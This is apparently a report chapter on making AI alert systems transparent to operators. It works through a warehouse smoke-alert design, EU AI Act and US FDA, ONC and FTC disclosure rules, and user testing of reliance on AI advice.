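The supervisor's information can be divided according to how soon she needs it. She has to be able to use the alert itself within seconds. The screen behind it can show whatever she needs in the next minute or so, and training and a one-page sheet can cover the rest before her shift.

Facts that are the same for every alert mostly belong on the sheet, because repeating them in each message makes the new information harder to find. The exceptions are the first action and her permission to act, since forgetting either could cost the most time. This is the full alert:

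> Possible smoke, loading bay. Open the picture now. Nobody has checked this. You may clear the building without asking anyone. Camera 14, 02:13.

"Possible smoke" distinguishes the message from one about an open door, and "possible" gives her a reason to look before clearing the building. The place comes early because it determines whom she would move first. The action, "Open the picture now", should be visible even if the phone shows only the start of the message. The next two sentences cover review status and permission, so that she doesn't wait for a colleague or a manager. The time matters if she reads the message late. If she reads it at 02:20, an unclear picture should worry her more, because any fire has had seven minutes to grow.

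The alert leaves out the confidence score, which the operator could easily mistake for the chance of fire. It also leaves out the written reason, because she is about to see the plume for herself.

### What to show one step away

Tapping the alert opens the second screen. It shows the pictures first, then two short notices and three buttons.

| On the second screen | The decision it changes |
|---|---|
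| Live picture from camera 14, with a running clock | Whether there is visible smoke, and whether the picture has frozen |
| A replay of the ten seconds after the alert | Whether the plume thinned out like steam or kept growing |
| Live picture from camera 13, across the bay | Whether something is burning out of camera 14's view |
| "Cleaning machine booked here 02:00–02:30. Can you see it?" | Whether the plume has a harmless source |
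| "No repeat alerts from camera 14 until 02:18." | Whether a silent phone means that the danger has passed |
| Button: "Smoke or flames. Clear the building." | Whether to evacuate everyone |
| Button: "Can't tell. Clear the bay." | Whether to act before she is sure |
| Button: "Harmless. I can see the source." | Whether to close the alert |

The notice about the cleaning machine ends with a question because a booking does not prove that the machine is there. Without the question, the operator might read the notice as an explanation and stop looking.

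The middle button lets her act when the picture is dark or a trailer blocks the view. With the costs assumed earlier, clearing the whole building is worthwhile when the chance of fire exceeds about 2 per cent. If clearing only the bay costs a tenth as much and protects the people most at risk, it is worthwhile above about 0.2 per cent. An unclear picture leaves the chance at roughly 1 per cent, between the two thresholds, so she should get the driver out of his cab before investigating.

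The last button opens a short list (steam, dust, exhaust), and she has to choose one before the alert will close. This light form of cognitive forcing applies only to dismissing an alert because, under the same assumptions, a missed fire is far worse than a needless evacuation. Her answer also gives the provider a record of what triggered the alert. The studies above did not test this arrangement, so the employer should watch for supervisors who choose "steam" every time just to clear the screen.

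The list has no "nothing there" option because smoke may have drifted behind a trailer. If the lack of that option makes her clear the bay too often, the employer should add a camera or a light.

The second screen leaves out the heatmap and the ranked factors. They would not help her tell smoke from steam, and they would take up space the pictures need on a phone. She also cannot choose a more detailed version during an alert. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that greater transparency made people's use of automation more accurate, but that letting them choose the level worked no better than a fixed setting.

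### What to explain before the shift

*Transparent systems, opaque results* provides some support for explaining an aid in advance. In a simulated task of avoiding collisions at sea, telling people beforehand which features of the situation the aid used made them follow its advice more and perform better. The benefit might have been smaller if the aid had often been wrong.

The supervisor's sheet has seven lines.

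| On the sheet | The decision it changes |
|---|---|
| "About 1 in 100 smoke alerts is a real fire. Open the picture every time." | Whether to keep looking after a run of false alarms |
| "Steam, dust and exhaust can cause alerts. Close an alert only if you can see the source." | Whether to dismiss an alert |
| "In tests, the software missed 5 in 100 fires in plain view. If you see or smell smoke, raise the alarm yourself." | Whether to act without an alert |
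| "No camera sees behind parked trailers or into the battery room. Walk past both every hour." | Where to go on her rounds |
| "If a camera stops, your phone will tell you. Watch that area yourself until it is back." | Whether to rely on silence from that area |
| "Clearing the bay or the building is your decision. The company accepts that you will sometimes do it for nothing." | Whether fear of blame holds her back |
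| "This sheet is for version 4.2. If your phone shows another version, ask the duty engineer for a new sheet." | Whether to rely on the other six lines |

The line about whose decision it is may matter more when an AI is involved. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 military cadets and officers decided whether to launch simulated drone attacks. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated their responsibility for the decision at 69 with AI advice and 75 without it. They also felt slightly less responsible with 4 seconds to decide than with 15. These differences are small, and the study did not report that time pressure changed the decisions, so they are only a modest reason to state whose decision it is.

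A supervisor who has read the sheet once may not remember it during an alert. Her training should include a few test alerts on her own phone, with steam in one and artificial smoke in another, so that she has used all three buttons before she needs them.

### Whether leaving things out is opacity

The supervisor never sees the score, the threshold, the list of buildings where the provider tested the software, or the pictures the software learned from. One could object that this defeats the purpose of transparency, because somebody else has decided what she needs to know and she cannot ask about facts she does not know exist. Whoever decides may also have something to hide. For example, a provider could call its miss rate "too technical for operators" because the figure is embarrassing.

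The experiments with crowded displays are a partial answer. If an extra detail makes people accept more wrong advice, adding it makes them understand the situation less well, even though they have more information. This justifies keeping the detail off the alert, but the supervisor should still be able to read it in the full documentation during a quiet hour, and the sheet should include the documentation's location.

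The provider and the employer should also have to justify each omission by the test used for the system's limits, which is whether a supervisor who knew the fact would act differently on some night. The miss rate passes this test and has to appear on the sheet, because it gives her a reason to trust her own nose when the phone is silent. The threshold of 0.55 does not pass, because she can neither change it nor work out from it how likely a fire is. If a supervisor can describe a night on which an omitted fact would have changed what she did, the provider and the employer should put it back.

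An urgent warning, such as one that a camera has stopped, has to appear on a supervisor's phone without her asking for it, because she may not look for it. Participants in Kokje and colleagues' study asked for advice in only about a quarter of cases, although it took a single key press. A busy supervisor will probably open a manual far less often.

The objection is strongest for information that affects the supervisor but not her decisions. The software may record how quickly she opens each alert, and her employer may use those times to judge her work. Knowing this might not change what she does about smoke at 02:13, so the information would fail the test. She still has a right to know, and her employer should tell her before her first shift with the system.

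## What laws and regulators require to be disclosed

The warehouse supervisor's sheet depends on facts that only the provider has, such as how many fires its software missed in tests. A law can require the provider to disclose them, but most disclosure laws require disclosure to the organisation that buys the system or to a regulator, not to the person on duty. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules. The United States has no equivalent federal law and relies on medical-device law, the certification of health records and a general ban on deceptive claims.

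### Which alert systems the EU's AI Act covers

The Act's main disclosure duties apply only to high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body must assess before sale under the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I. Annex III lists sensitive uses that can also make a system high-risk, such as critical infrastructure, employment and emergency dispatch. The table applies these rules to several kinds of alert.

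| Alert system | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alarm in a hospital | Normally yes | Medical device that needs an outside assessment |
| Fire alarm control in a cloud data centre | Yes | Safety component of critical digital infrastructure |
| Software that ranks emergency calls | Yes | Annex III names this use |
| Smoke alerts in an ordinary warehouse | Probably not | Neither annex seems to cover it |
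| Gun detection on school cameras | Probably not, unless it also identifies people or dispatches police | Annex III does not name weapon detection |
| Collision warnings on a ship | Possibly, but Article 13 does not apply directly | Separate EU rules govern marine equipment |

The Act's recitals, which explain its articles, give the example of "fire alarm controlling systems in cloud computing centres". This category is meant to protect services that society depends on, so the same smoke detector could be high-risk in a data centre with nobody inside but not in a warehouse where a driver is asleep in his cab.

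The warehouse software could still become high-risk if the employer used it to evaluate how quickly the supervisor responds to alerts, since Annex III covers monitoring and evaluating workers. The employer would then have to tell her about the software before using it, but her right to know how many fires it misses would be less clear.

### What the provider must tell the deployer

If the provider also sold its smoke detector to a cloud data centre as part of the fire alarm system, Article 13 would apply. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 13* requires the provider to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The table lists what the instructions must contain, with invented examples.

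| Item | Required content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Provider's identity and contact details | "Report missed fires to this number." |
| (b)(i) | Intended purpose | "Detects indoor smoke with fixed cameras." |
| (b)(ii) | Tested and expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what may affect them | "Caught 95 of 100 fires in tests. Nobody has tested it with the lights off." |
| (b)(iii) | Circumstances that may create risks, including foreseeable misuse | "Do not remove your ordinary smoke detectors." |
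| (b)(iv) | Features that help to explain an output, where applicable | "Each alert includes a ten-second clip." |
| (b)(v) | Performance for particular groups of people, when appropriate | Seldom relevant to smoke, but vital for a fall alarm |
| (b)(vi) | Input requirements or relevant facts about training and test data, when appropriate | "Tested in 12 buildings with ceilings of 6 to 10 metres." |
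| (b)(vii) | Help with interpreting outputs, where applicable | "The score is not the chance of fire." |
| (c) | Changes the provider planned at the first assessment, if any | "Updates may move the threshold between 0.50 and 0.60." |
| (d) | Measures for human oversight | "Staff can open the live picture and dismiss an alert." |
| (e) | Hardware, expected lifetime, maintenance and updates | "Clean the lenses every month." |
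| (f) | How to collect, store and interpret logs, where relevant | "Export scores and alert times from this menu." |

This covers much of what the supervisor's employer needs for her sheet, including the miss rate and the test conditions. But item (b)(ii) leaves the choice of accuracy measures largely to the provider, which could report low error rates and omit the predictive value. The provider cannot calculate that value without the deployer's estimate of the local base rate. A deployer that wants help with the calculation can best rely on item (b)(vii), because nobody can use an alert appropriately if they wrongly believe it is nearly always right.

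Under item (b)(iv), the provider must describe any features of the system that explain its outputs. appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, links explainability techniques to this item and to the one on interpreting outputs. A heatmap could therefore help a provider comply even if it doesn't help anyone tell smoke from steam.

Article 13 covers information about the system, not about individual alerts. Instructions for use cannot show whether a colleague cancelled an alert two minutes ago, so even perfect instructions would have left the Kenwood principal with outdated information.

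### What guarantees that the operator is told

The instructions must be comprehensible to the deployer, which in the data centre is the company. Its engineers may understand a false-positive rate that the night guard does not. Two other articles are meant to help the information reach the guard.

Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that the people who oversee it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

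- understand its capacities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or override its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, because training people about it did not reduce their errors of omission in Skitka's study. A provider that only adds a paragraph about automation bias to the manual therefore has little reason to expect guards to find the fires the software misses.

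Article 26 requires the deployer to use the system according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative, which could mean keeping the lights on where a camera needs them.

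In practice, Article 26 should oblige the data centre to pass on the system's main limits, because a guard who does not know which rooms a smoke detector cannot monitor is hardly competent to oversee it. However, the duty protects only the people the company assigns to oversight, and the Act does not specify that they include everyone who acts on an alert. The data centre might assign oversight to an engineer who works by day, while the guard only receives the messages. If these rules had applied to Kenwood's system, its overseers would have been the district's reviewers, but probably not the principal, whose call brought the police. Article 4 of the Act, on AI literacy, does not fill this gap, because it does not list what staff must be told about a particular product.

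An older EU law, Directive 2009/104 on work equipment, does more for the warehouse supervisor. It requires employers to give workers adequate information about the equipment they use, with written instructions where appropriate. The information must cover conditions of use and foreseeable abnormal situations, and the workers concerned must be able to understand it. A camera alarm probably counts as work equipment, whatever its class under the AI Act. But the employer can pass on only what it knows, and if the warehouse system is not high-risk, Article 13 of the AI Act does not oblige the provider to disclose the system's miss rate.

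### Explanations for affected people

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives some affected people the right to ask for an explanation after a decision is made. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, the deployer must explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone and an adverse impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights.

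Suppose emergency-call software gave a man's call a low priority and the ambulance came late. He could ask what part the software played and why the dispatcher accepted its ranking. A good answer would describe what both the people and the software did. At Kenwood, for example, describing only the model would have left out the cancellation and the principal's call.

The right applies only to systems in Annex III, and not to those for critical infrastructure. It would therefore not normally cover a hospital's sepsis alarm, which is high-risk as a medical device, or the data centre's smoke detector. It also applies only when someone has made a decision based on the system's output. If software misses a fire, there is no such decision for an injured driver to ask about, and he would depend on accident investigators and their access to the logs.

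### Later dates and little guidance

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them from the original dates of 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. Articles 14 and 26 follow the same timetable. Most systems on the market by then will stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by a final deadline. A company that buys an alert system in early 2027 may therefore never receive Article 13 instructions for it.

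The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* concern Article 50, which covers matters such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. They do not explain how to write instructions for an alarm. More detail should come from a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight (draft prEN 18229-1). Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard, regulators presume that a provider who follows it complies with the articles it covers.

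### When nobody has time to read

Disclosure can also determine whether a product needs a regulator's approval. In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this "non-device" decision support. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) distinguishes it from "device" decision support, which the agency regulates. The FDA issued new guidance on how to distinguish the two on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. The guidance is not legally binding, but it shows developers how the agency interprets the law.

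The later version, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), explains four criteria, all of which exempt software has to meet:

1. It does not process medical images or signals, such as the trace of a heartbeat.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional without replacing the professional's judgement.
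4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends stating who should use the software and for which patients, what data it needs, how the developer built and tested it, and how well it performed. The output should also show relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected data. The agency warns against information overload and suggests putting the facts most important to the decision first and making further detail available.

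In one FDA example where the decision is not urgent, software recommends follow-up after an annual mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. The software fails the fourth criterion because the clinician cannot tell which inputs it considers, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables influenced the recommendation. If the developer disclosed all this, the software might no longer need regulation as a device.

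A sepsis alarm cannot gain an exemption in this way, because the FDA treats software as a device if it detects a life-threatening condition and raises an alarm, however well the developer documents it. The agency reasons that in urgent situations a professional is "unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis of the recommendation".

The same reasoning applies outside medicine. An exempt product can reach patients without the FDA checking that it works, so the safeguard is the clinician who reviews each recommendation. She needs both information and time to do that. If a nurse has two minutes to respond to an alarm and needs five to review its basis, a clearer explanation that cuts the review to four minutes still doesn't let her finish. She has to trust the alarm, so someone else must establish beforehand that it is trustworthy. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation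 bias, and Tatasciore and Loft's experiment with shorter deadlines suggests the same.

Disclosure can still help with urgent alarms. Before her shift, a nurse can learn how many alerts are true and which patients the software works poorly for. The FDA's argument concerns the basis of a particular recommendation, which does not exist until the alarm sounds. Regulatory approval also cannot replace local figures. Epic's sepsis model performed very differently from one hospital to another, and a nurse could not have learned from a regulator's review of average results how well it worked at hers.

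Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA also still has not defined "time-critical". The agency's examples suggest that it reads the term broadly. It does not intend to enforce device rules against certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but it would if the same software predicted an event within 24 hours. A nurse could review a lot of evidence in a day, so the FDA either expects clinicians to act much sooner on such a prediction or has other reasons for caution.

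In the 2022 version of the FDA's guidance, urgency counted against software under the third criterion. The January revision moved it to the fourth, but lawyers writing in the National Law Review found that some of the old wording remained and thought this might be an oversight. The version reissued on 29 January deleted references to time-critical decisions on two pages to match the earlier change. Covington notes that the FDA's overall approach to urgent software has not changed. Moving urgency to the fourth criterion does make the reasoning clearer, because it ties urgency to the user's chance to review the basis for a recommendation.

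The exemption covers only advice to health professionals, whom the FDA defines as people with a licence, registration or certificate to provide care. That includes nurses but not a daughter who receives alerts about her father's blood sugar. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device, even if it explains them fully, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some products. The guidance barely covers lay people, but they are less able than nurses to review a recommendation, so the case for testing the product first is stronger.

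The same is true of the night supervisor, who has about a minute to spare and no training in machine learning. In many countries, smoke detectors must pass standard tests before a builder may install them. A well-written sheet cannot replace those tests if an employer relies on camera software instead of smoke detectors.

### The model card in American health records

The United States also had a rule that brought disclosure unusually close to the operator. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies electronic health record software. According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), certification is voluntary, but more than 96 per cent of hospitals and 78 per cent of office-based doctors use certified products. One reason is that they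 can lose Medicare money if they don't.

The HTI-1 rule added what ONC calls the AI "model card". Developers who supplied a predictive tool as part of a certified record had to let clinical users look up facts about it, called source attributes. Alabama HIMSS's *Healthcare Reform* lists alerts among the tools that could count as predictive, and notes that the descriptions had to be complete, up to date and in plain language. Developers had to comply from 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*.

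A predictive tool had 31 source attributes, which covered its purpose and intended users, the uses its developer cautioned against, its inputs and training data, tests on outside data, measures of accuracy and fairness, and plans for updates. HHS (2023) announced that clinical users would get a consistent baseline of information for judging whether an algorithm was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. A nurse who doubted a sepsis alert could look up these attributes herself, which Article 13 of the EU's AI Act does not guarantee.

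In December 2025 ONC proposed to abolish the model card as part of a rule, HTI-5, that would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* says the rule aims to reduce burden and costs. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* attributes the model card's proposed removal to a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and to the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

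ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026. Although it removed only 14 criteria, it still eliminated the model card requirement. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, the rule ends the duties to support source attributes, let users see and change them, and manage the risks of predictive tools. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) explains that the removal covers tools based on clinical guidelines as well as predictive ones. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, with some provisions following on 1 January 2027, so the model card will have been compulsory for about two years.

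ONC's reasons included reports from developers that most clinical users did not engage with the information. This is plausible, since clinicians are unlikely to read 31 entries while caring for a deteriorating patient, but the developers also had an interest in the result because they bore the cost. Even if they were right, low use by clinicians is a weak argument for abolishing the card. A hospital committee might read it once, before choosing a product or setting a threshold, and thereby affect thousands of alerts, but that reading would hardly change a count of clinicians' clicks. Low use by clinicians better supports giving the hospital the full card and showing nurses only a few lines of it.

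Hospitals can still ask for the same facts in their contracts, and some developers will probably keep publishing them. But a small rural hospital has less power to insist than a large university one. According to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), hospitals and clinicians objected that without standard disclosures, the work of vetting AI shifts to them. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule, possibly HTI-6.

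### Evolv and the law on deception

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims in almost any trade. In November 2024 it accused Evolv, the maker of the weapon scanners in Baltimore's schools, of making false claims about how well its products detected weapons and ignored harmless objects. Under the settlement, Evolv paid no fine, but it had to let certain schools cancel their contracts and may not make unsupported claims about matters such as detection and false alarms.

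The FTC compares what a company has claimed with the evidence the company had for the claim, so it did not need a list of compulsory disclosures for this. Even a literally true statement can be deceptive if it would give a reasonable buyer a false impression. If the warehouse's provider advertised 99 per cent accuracy and buyers wrongly took this to mean that nearly all alerts were real, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive even though the figure was true.

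FTC action against misleading claims can reach products that the FDA and the AI Act do not cover, including smoke detectors in warehouses. But it mostly depends on a company having made a claim. An omission counts if it makes the company's other statements misleading, but the FTC has little to test when a provider says little about accuracy. The agency also usually acts after customers have bought the product. The Evolv settlement allowed schools to cancel contracts, but it did not give the guards operating the scanners any information about individual alerts.

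### Whether disclosure can be left to sellers

Compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary, according to an economic argument known as unravelling. If buyers can verify a product's quality and disclosure costs nothing, the provider with the lowest miss rate publishes it to win customers. Buyers then assume that the silent providers are worse, so the next best one gains by publishing too, and so on until only the worst stays silent. This works only if buyers also know which facts to ask for.

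Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested how people choose when they lack some facts about AI systems. Each of the 330 participants judged 30 cases involving skin lesions, loan applications and hotel reviews, and could decide each case themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and poor ones 15 per cent. Every good system had a high accuracy score, but so did a third of the poor ones, whose flawed training data made them fail outside the tests.

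Some participants saw no information about the systems, while others saw the accuracy scores. The table shows what a high score was worth in each market. The last column converts the participants' earnings into correct decisions.

| Poor systems among the ten | Good systems among those with a high score | Correct answers from a high-scoring system picked at random | Extra correct decisions in ten when people saw the scores |
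|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 1 of 4 | 34% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

In the worst market, a system with a score of about 90 per cent was right only a third of the time on average. The score described the test results accurately, but most of the systems with that score were poor. The base-rate problem therefore applies to products as well as to alerts.

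People who were not shown scores did not make up for this by learning from experience. They saw after every decision whether the answer was correct, but they still overestimated the number of poor systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many.

Another 30 people, all in the worst market, saw both the accuracy score and the quality of the training data, which let them identify the good system with certainty. Out of every ten decisions, they got about three more right than people who saw neither. They still relied on the system too little, delegating only 58 per cent of their decisions to it even though it was right 90 per cent of the time.

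In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, accuracy scores alone clearly helped when three or six of the ten systems were poor, but made no reliable difference when nine were, which is when buyers need protection most. The experiment held the sellers' behaviour fixed, so it does not show what sellers would choose to disclose. A provider whose product does well in tests but poorly in real buildings has a strong incentive to publish its accuracy and leave out details of its data. In the warehouse, that would mean advertising "95 of 100 fires caught" without mentioning that all the test buildings were bright and half empty.

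The experiment is artificial in ways that could exaggerate or understate the problem. A system that is right 15 per cent of the time on questions with two possible answers does far worse than random guessing, and few real products are that bad. But the participants got feedback after every decision, whereas a company whose smoke detector misses small fires may not find out for years. The warehouse's employer would probably learn even less from experience than the participants did.

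The evidence therefore favours a short compulsory list over leaving the choice to sellers. Erlei and colleagues also recommend minimum standards in a fixed format that sellers cannot manipulate. They support this with the example of restaurants, where visible hygiene grades improved practices, but they also note that public report cards led some healthcare providers to select their patients to improve their results. An alarm company could similarly improve its figures by testing its software only on large, smoky fires, so somebody also has to check how it obtained them.

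### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who receives the information | What they receive | When | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 13 | Deployer | Purpose, accuracy, limits, oversight, maintenance | With the system, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Usually the provider for Annex III and an outside body for Annex I, then national authorities |
| EU, Articles 14 and 26 | People the deployer assigns to oversight | Enough to understand, override and stop the system | Before and during use, from the same dates | Deployer, then national authorities |
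| EU, Article 86 | An affected person who asks | The AI's role and the decision's main elements | After the decision | National authorities |
| FDA, exempt software | Health professional | The basis of each recommendation | With enough time to review it | Developer first, though the FDA may disagree |
| FDA, regulated device | The FDA and users | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, instructions | Usually before sale | The FDA |
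| HTI-1, until HTI-5 | Clinical users of certified records | Model card | Whenever they look it up | Certification bodies |
| US law on deception | Anyone who relies on a company's claim | No fixed list, but claims need evidence | When the company makes the claim | FTC, usually afterwards |

The regimes with the strongest checks depend least on the operator. For example, the FDA can keep an unsafe alarm out of hospital wards whether or not nurses read the manual. HTI-1 gave clinicians the most direct access to information, but ONC abolished that access, partly because few clinicians seemed to use it. None of these regimes clearly requires an alert to show whether a colleague has already checked it.

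If the warehouse is in the EU, the employer has to instruct the supervisor about her equipment. The AI Act probably doesn't give the employer a right to the figures it needs, but the employer can ask for them in the contract. From December 2027, a provider that also serves data centres will have to write Article 13 instructions for those customers, and it could give the warehouse a copy with almost no extra work. If the provider refuses, the employer has a reason to look at another product.

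## Writing a transparency requirement and testing it with users

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent", but it does not specify any behaviour that a tester could observe. If a provider claimed that a 200-page manual met this duty, and a critic replied that nobody on a night shift would read it, neither could prove the other wrong. Employers buying an alert system can write a more precise requirement into the contract, even where the law does not oblige them to.

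### From a hazard to a requirement

The employer can work backwards from harm by identifying a wrong action that could hurt somebody, the belief that would lead an operator to take it, the information that would correct that belief, and the behaviour that would show the information had worked. The table lists these for one false alarm and one miss in the warehouse.

| | False alarm: steam under camera 14 | Miss: a charger smoulders in the battery room |
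|---|---|---|
| Harmful wrong action | She clears the building without looking, and staff take the next evacuation less seriously | She stays at her desk while the fire grows |
| Belief behind it | "Somebody has confirmed a fire." | "My phone is silent, so nothing is burning." |
| Information that corrects it | "Nobody has checked this. Open the picture now." | "No camera sees into the battery room. Walk past it every hour." |
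| Behaviour that proves it worked | In a drill with steam, she opens the picture, finds the source and closes the alert within a minute | In a drill with artificial smoke and no alert, she finds the smoke within an hour and raises the alarm |

A supervisor who pressed "Harmless" every time would pass the steam drill, so the test also needs a drill with artificial smoke and the same message. The belief listed in the table is only a guess. She may instead clear the building because she fears blame for hesitating, and a clearer review status would not change her response. The tester should therefore ask her afterwards why she acted as she did.

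The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) similarly starts with critical tasks, which it defines as tasks that could cause serious harm if users do them wrongly or not at all. It gives more weight to the severity of the harm than to its probability, because manufacturers discover many errors only by watching people use the device.

A complete requirement also specifies the users, the conditions and the pass mark:

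> At least 95 in 100 night supervisors who finished the standard training a week or more earlier find smoke in the battery room within an hour of its start, when there is no alert and the number of deliveries is normal.

The employer could meet this requirement with a printed sheet, a reminder on the phone or a shorter route for the rounds, as long as supervisors find the smoke.

### Safer design before warnings

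A battery could smoulder for up to an hour between the hourly walks, and a smoke detector on the ceiling would probably find the smoke much sooner. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, does not apply to warehouses, but its order of preference is useful there. According to BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, a manufacturer should first try to remove a risk through safe design, then add protective measures, and then use warnings, instructions and training for what remains. The detector would come before the hourly walk in this order.

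Charging the batteries in a separate shelter outside would be a safer design for the battery room. Detectors and sprinklers are protective measures, and the line on the supervisor's sheet is information. BSI counts alarms as protective measures, so the AI system ranks below a safer design, and the sheet that explains the system's gaps ranks below both.

The FDA says information ranks last because people have to remember it or look it up, may not have it at hand, and gradually forget what they learned in training. The agency still wants manufacturers to provide warnings wherever a design change cannot rule out an error.

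In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a user ignores a valid warning that a device is overheating because the device has often given false alarms. The first possible remedy is to reduce the false alarms, followed by a more prominent warning in the manual and training. A more prominent warning alone would leave the user with the same good reason to disbelieve it.

The manufacturer must also verify that each measure works and does not create new risks. A camera in the battery room would close a gap in coverage, but it might cause false alarms if the software misclassified reflections as smoke. If the remaining risk is unacceptable and the benefits do not outweigh it, BSI says the manufacturer must change the device, restrict its use or abandon it.

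### Usability standards and transparency levels

IEC 62366-1, the international standard on usability engineering for medical devices, covers mistakes that people make even when the device works as designed. Manufacturers test early versions to find weaknesses and unexpected errors, then test the final design. The FDA revised its guidance in August 2026. Research Collective, a human-factors consultancy, says the new definitions draw more directly on IEC 62366-1 and ISO 14971, but the process is largely unchanged.

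According to the 2016 guidance, a credible final test has participants who resemble the real users and perform every critical task under realistic conditions. They may consult the instructions if real users could, but the tester does not tell them to. They do not think aloud, because that would change how they use the device. The test takes place between an hour and several days after training, so that participants can forget things as they would at work.

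For the warehouse, this means a drill at three in the morning, a week after training, with a lorry waiting. A demonstration in a meeting room straight after training would probably make the product look better than it is. If participants fail a critical task, the FDA accepts a promise of additional training only if the manufacturer has data showing that the training reduces the risk enough.

IEEE 7001 takes a different approach, with levels of transparency that an inspector can check. Winfield and colleagues list the draft's levels for users of robots:

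1. a manual that explains how the robot behaves in different circumstances;
2. an interactive simulation or visual guide;
3. an answer to "why did you just do that?";
4. an answer to "what would you do if …?".

The draft leaves level 5 undefined for users. The IEEE published the full standard in March 2022.

An inspector only has to establish whether the required feature is demonstrably present, and two inspectors are much more likely to agree on that than on whether a system is "sufficiently transparent". But a warehouse product could reach level 3 with a button that gives an accurate reason for each alert, even if the reasons led supervisors to accept more false alarms. Winfield and colleagues warn that explanations can cause over-confidence. The levels are a good checklist of what to build, but only a drill can show whether those features help supervisors.

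For accident investigators, level 2 requires a log of sensor inputs, users' commands and the machine's actions, with dates and times, and level 4 adds the reasons for the machine's main decisions. An equivalent warehouse log would show when the supervisor opened the picture and what she pressed. Winfield and colleagues also recommend explaining why a product does not need a higher level. The provider might write, "There is no 'why' button because the supervisor can see the plume."

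### Measuring understanding and decisions

Comprehension is the easiest thing to measure, because the tester can ask questions about the system and count the correct answers. The FDA recommends open, neutral questions, such as "If your phone is silent, what do you know about the battery room?" A leading question, such as "You do know that no camera covers the battery room?", would give away the answer.

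Users who correctly answer a question about an instruction may still not follow it. The FDA describes people testing a blood-glucose meter who had read that they should disinfect a finger before pricking it. Several skipped this step and explained, "that's just not how I do it."

Suppose a test measures the decisions of two trainee supervisors, Ines and Paul. Each judges 100 clips, half showing smoke and half steam. For each clip, they give a first answer, see the software's verdict and then give a final answer. The software is right on 80 clips. Ines and Paul happen to give the same first answers, 70 of which are right.

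| First answer | Software's verdict | Clips | Ines's final answer right | Paul's final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 24 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All clips | | 100 | 82 | 82 |

Their totals are equal, but Ines almost always follows the software and Paul often overrules it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, capture this difference with two measures:

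relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Ines's relative AI reliance is 24/25, or 96 per cent, and her relative self-reliance is 3/15, or 20 per cent. Paul's figures are 60 and 80 per cent. Both measures leave out the 60 clips on which the trainees and the software agreed at first because, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) points out, agreement does not clearly show whether somebody relied on the system.

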